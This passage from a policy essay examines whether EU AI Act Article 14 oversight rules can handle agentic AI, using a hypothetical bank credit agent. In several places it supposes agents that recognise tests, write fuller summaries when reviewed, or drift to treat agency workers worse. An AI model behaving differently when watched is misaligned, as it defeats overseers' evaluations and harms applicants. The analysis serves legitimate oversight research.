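Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory" oversight to address the problem of too many small actions. Before the agent starts, the overseer writes a "normative agenda" that covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a case to a person. The overseer then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda.

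The credit agent's agenda might include four rules: a complete file matters more than a quick decision, the agent may not contact employers, people in irregular work should not face heavier demands than others, and cases with a missing reply go to an officer. The last rule would have prevented the applicant's refusal. The third gives the officer something to check across many cases, and a reason to look for self-employed people who gave up.

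*Article 14 at runtime* argues instead for evidence of oversight at each action. That evidence would help the bank reconstruct the mistaken refusal. But the bank could not tell from any single request for documents that self-employed applicants were receiving three times as many, so it needs both kinds of check.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14, but it can't satisfy item (d) on its own. Item (d) requires that a person be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and rules written in advance can't do that for a later applicant. Baum and colleagues accept this, since they want the agenda to complement case-by-case intervention and specify when to use it. They also acknowledge that an agenda can become paperwork that only gives the appearance of control.

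The agenda helps only if the agent follows it when nobody is inspecting. Baum and colleagues call not following it a compliance failure and hold the provider answerable. They do not think current agents meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that if effective oversight requires those conditions, companies should defer high-risk deployments until agents can meet them. This seems too strict for the bank's refusals, which an officer can review one by one. It is more persuasive for the requests for documents, which are too numerous to review and can drive people away before anyone looks at their case.

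### Drift and substantial modification

The bank assesses its agent before using it, but the agent may behave differently a year later. The Act deals with such changes through the rules on "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). Whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on whether the bank foresaw it in its original conformity assessment, the check against the high-risk requirements. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, and the modification can also turn a deployer into a provider.

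Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can change. In one, the agent chooses among document services that the bank listed and tested. The bank foresaw this variation, so no modification has occurred. In another, the agent updates its weights every night using officers' decisions. If the assessment did not cover these updates, the change may well be substantial.

Unplanned drift is the hardest case. Suppose the agent keeps notes from one application to the next. After a few months it has noted that people who work through staffing agencies rarely answer a second request, and it stops sending them one. Nobody has changed the model or its instructions, but some applicants now have less chance to correct their files. On Nannini and colleagues' view, the bank would have to be able to detect and describe such a shift to know whether the agent was still within the limits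 of its assessment.

Donnelly, in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, describes a dilemma about agents that call new outside services. If every new service counts as a substantial modification, the provider must constantly reassess the agent, which he calls absurd. If none does, important changes go unassessed. This problem arises for an agent that picks tools from an open and changing list, but a bank does not need to build one. It can assess a fixed list of services and block the rest.

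Drift is also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the agent asked 30% of applicants for more documents when the bank assessed it. In a month with 400 applicants, chance alone would usually produce a figure between about 25.5% and 34.5%, so a rise to 33% would be weak evidence of drift. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules. The bank could then run the old and new versions several times on the same 400 files and compare the results.

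This comparison assumes that the agent treats an old file in a test as it would treat a live application. An agent that recognised the test might behave as it did when it was assessed. The proposed remedy for drift therefore relies on a version of the passive-system assumption, even though Nannini and colleagues warn elsewhere that agents may evade oversight. Using logs of what the agent did with real applicants avoids much of this problem, but again makes it hard to separate drift from chance.

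### The unfinished standard

A technical standard could settle some of these questions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Once a standard is final and the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in the last quarter of the year. In October the European Parliament's briefing still listed only the quality-management standard as published. The Commission has also not yet issued its guidance on meeting the high-risk requirements.

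Nannini and colleagues say that any standard for Article 14 must deal with agents that evade oversight. They infer this from the Act because the draft standard is confidential. Their inference is a reasonable account of what a good standard would contain, but weak evidence of what this one will contain. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the Commission to make sure that the committee addresses agents explicitly, so they evidently see a risk that it will not.

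### Replies from the Act's defenders

Donnelly, writing for a company that sells AI governance software, accepts that agents strain the Act's oversight rules but thinks the Act can adapt. He argues, among other things, that its definition of an AI system is technology-neutral. The definition covers varying levels of autonomy and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments, so it easily includes agents. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks agents escape the Act, but it doesn't support the defence of the passive-system assumption, because it brings under Article 14 the systems that the scope premise leaves out.

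Neutrality also has limits, and a general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because a high-risk agent is built on it. The bank's agent is high-risk because the bank built it to assess borrowers. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, suggests that the Commission's draft guidelines could make all general-purpose models high-risk, because the guidelines treat linked systems as one. But the guidelines combine systems, and a model alone is not a system.

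Donnelly also relies on the requirement that oversight be commensurate with a system's autonomy. He thinks it invites standards that specify checkpoints, audit trails and limits on what agents may do, without requiring a person at every step. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that an agent's autonomy is not a "level" or a slider. That seems wrong about the bank, which can give its agent more or less freedom by granting or withholding permission to send refusals. But the objection is right that one label for the whole agent would be too crude, since the agent may read documents on its own and still need approval to send letters.

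The reply is sound but incomplete. The bank must match its oversight to the agent's autonomy, but this requirement does not show that the available methods are good enough. An audit trail helps only if someone can recognise from it that the agent misread a payslip.

#### A system that nobody can oversee

The strongest reply is that Article 14 excludes a high-risk system from the market if people cannot oversee it effectively. Nannini and colleagues apply this to agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. They argue that a provider who cannot show that its agent still behaves as it did when assessed fails the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring, and may not sell the agent. They call this "the current legal position", but they wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Until December 2027 the bank can run its agent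 without breaching Article 14, although data-protection law on automated decisions already applies.

The argument is strong because it puts the burden of proof on the provider. If the bank can't show that its officers are able to oversee the agent, a regulator doesn't need to show that the agent evades oversight.

In practice the bank will usually judge this for itself. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires no regulatory approval before a system reaches the market, and requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. A bank could test its agent and certify it in good faith, even if the agent behaved well because it recognised the test. The exclusion therefore works best against agents whose faults are visible. Nannini and colleagues add that providers lack validated methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems. If so, a strict regulator would have to keep nearly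 all such systems out of high-risk uses, and commercial pressure to accept weaker proof would be strong.

This reply is a fairly good defence of the Act, but it requires giving up the argument for the passive-system assumption. If Article 14 keeps an uncontrollable agent off the market, it governs that agent rather than leaving strategic AI to Chapter V. The bank must then find out how the agent responds to oversight.

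Article 14 excludes systems that people cannot oversee effectively, which are not the same as systems that respond to oversight. The defence therefore cannot rely on the article to ensure that every system lawfully on the market is passive. If the credit agent writes fuller summaries when it detects a review, it is not passive, but the bank might still use it lawfully if officers see the original payslips and approve every refusal. Article 14 would exclude a passive agent whose notes slowly changed its treatment of agency workers in a way the bank could not trace.
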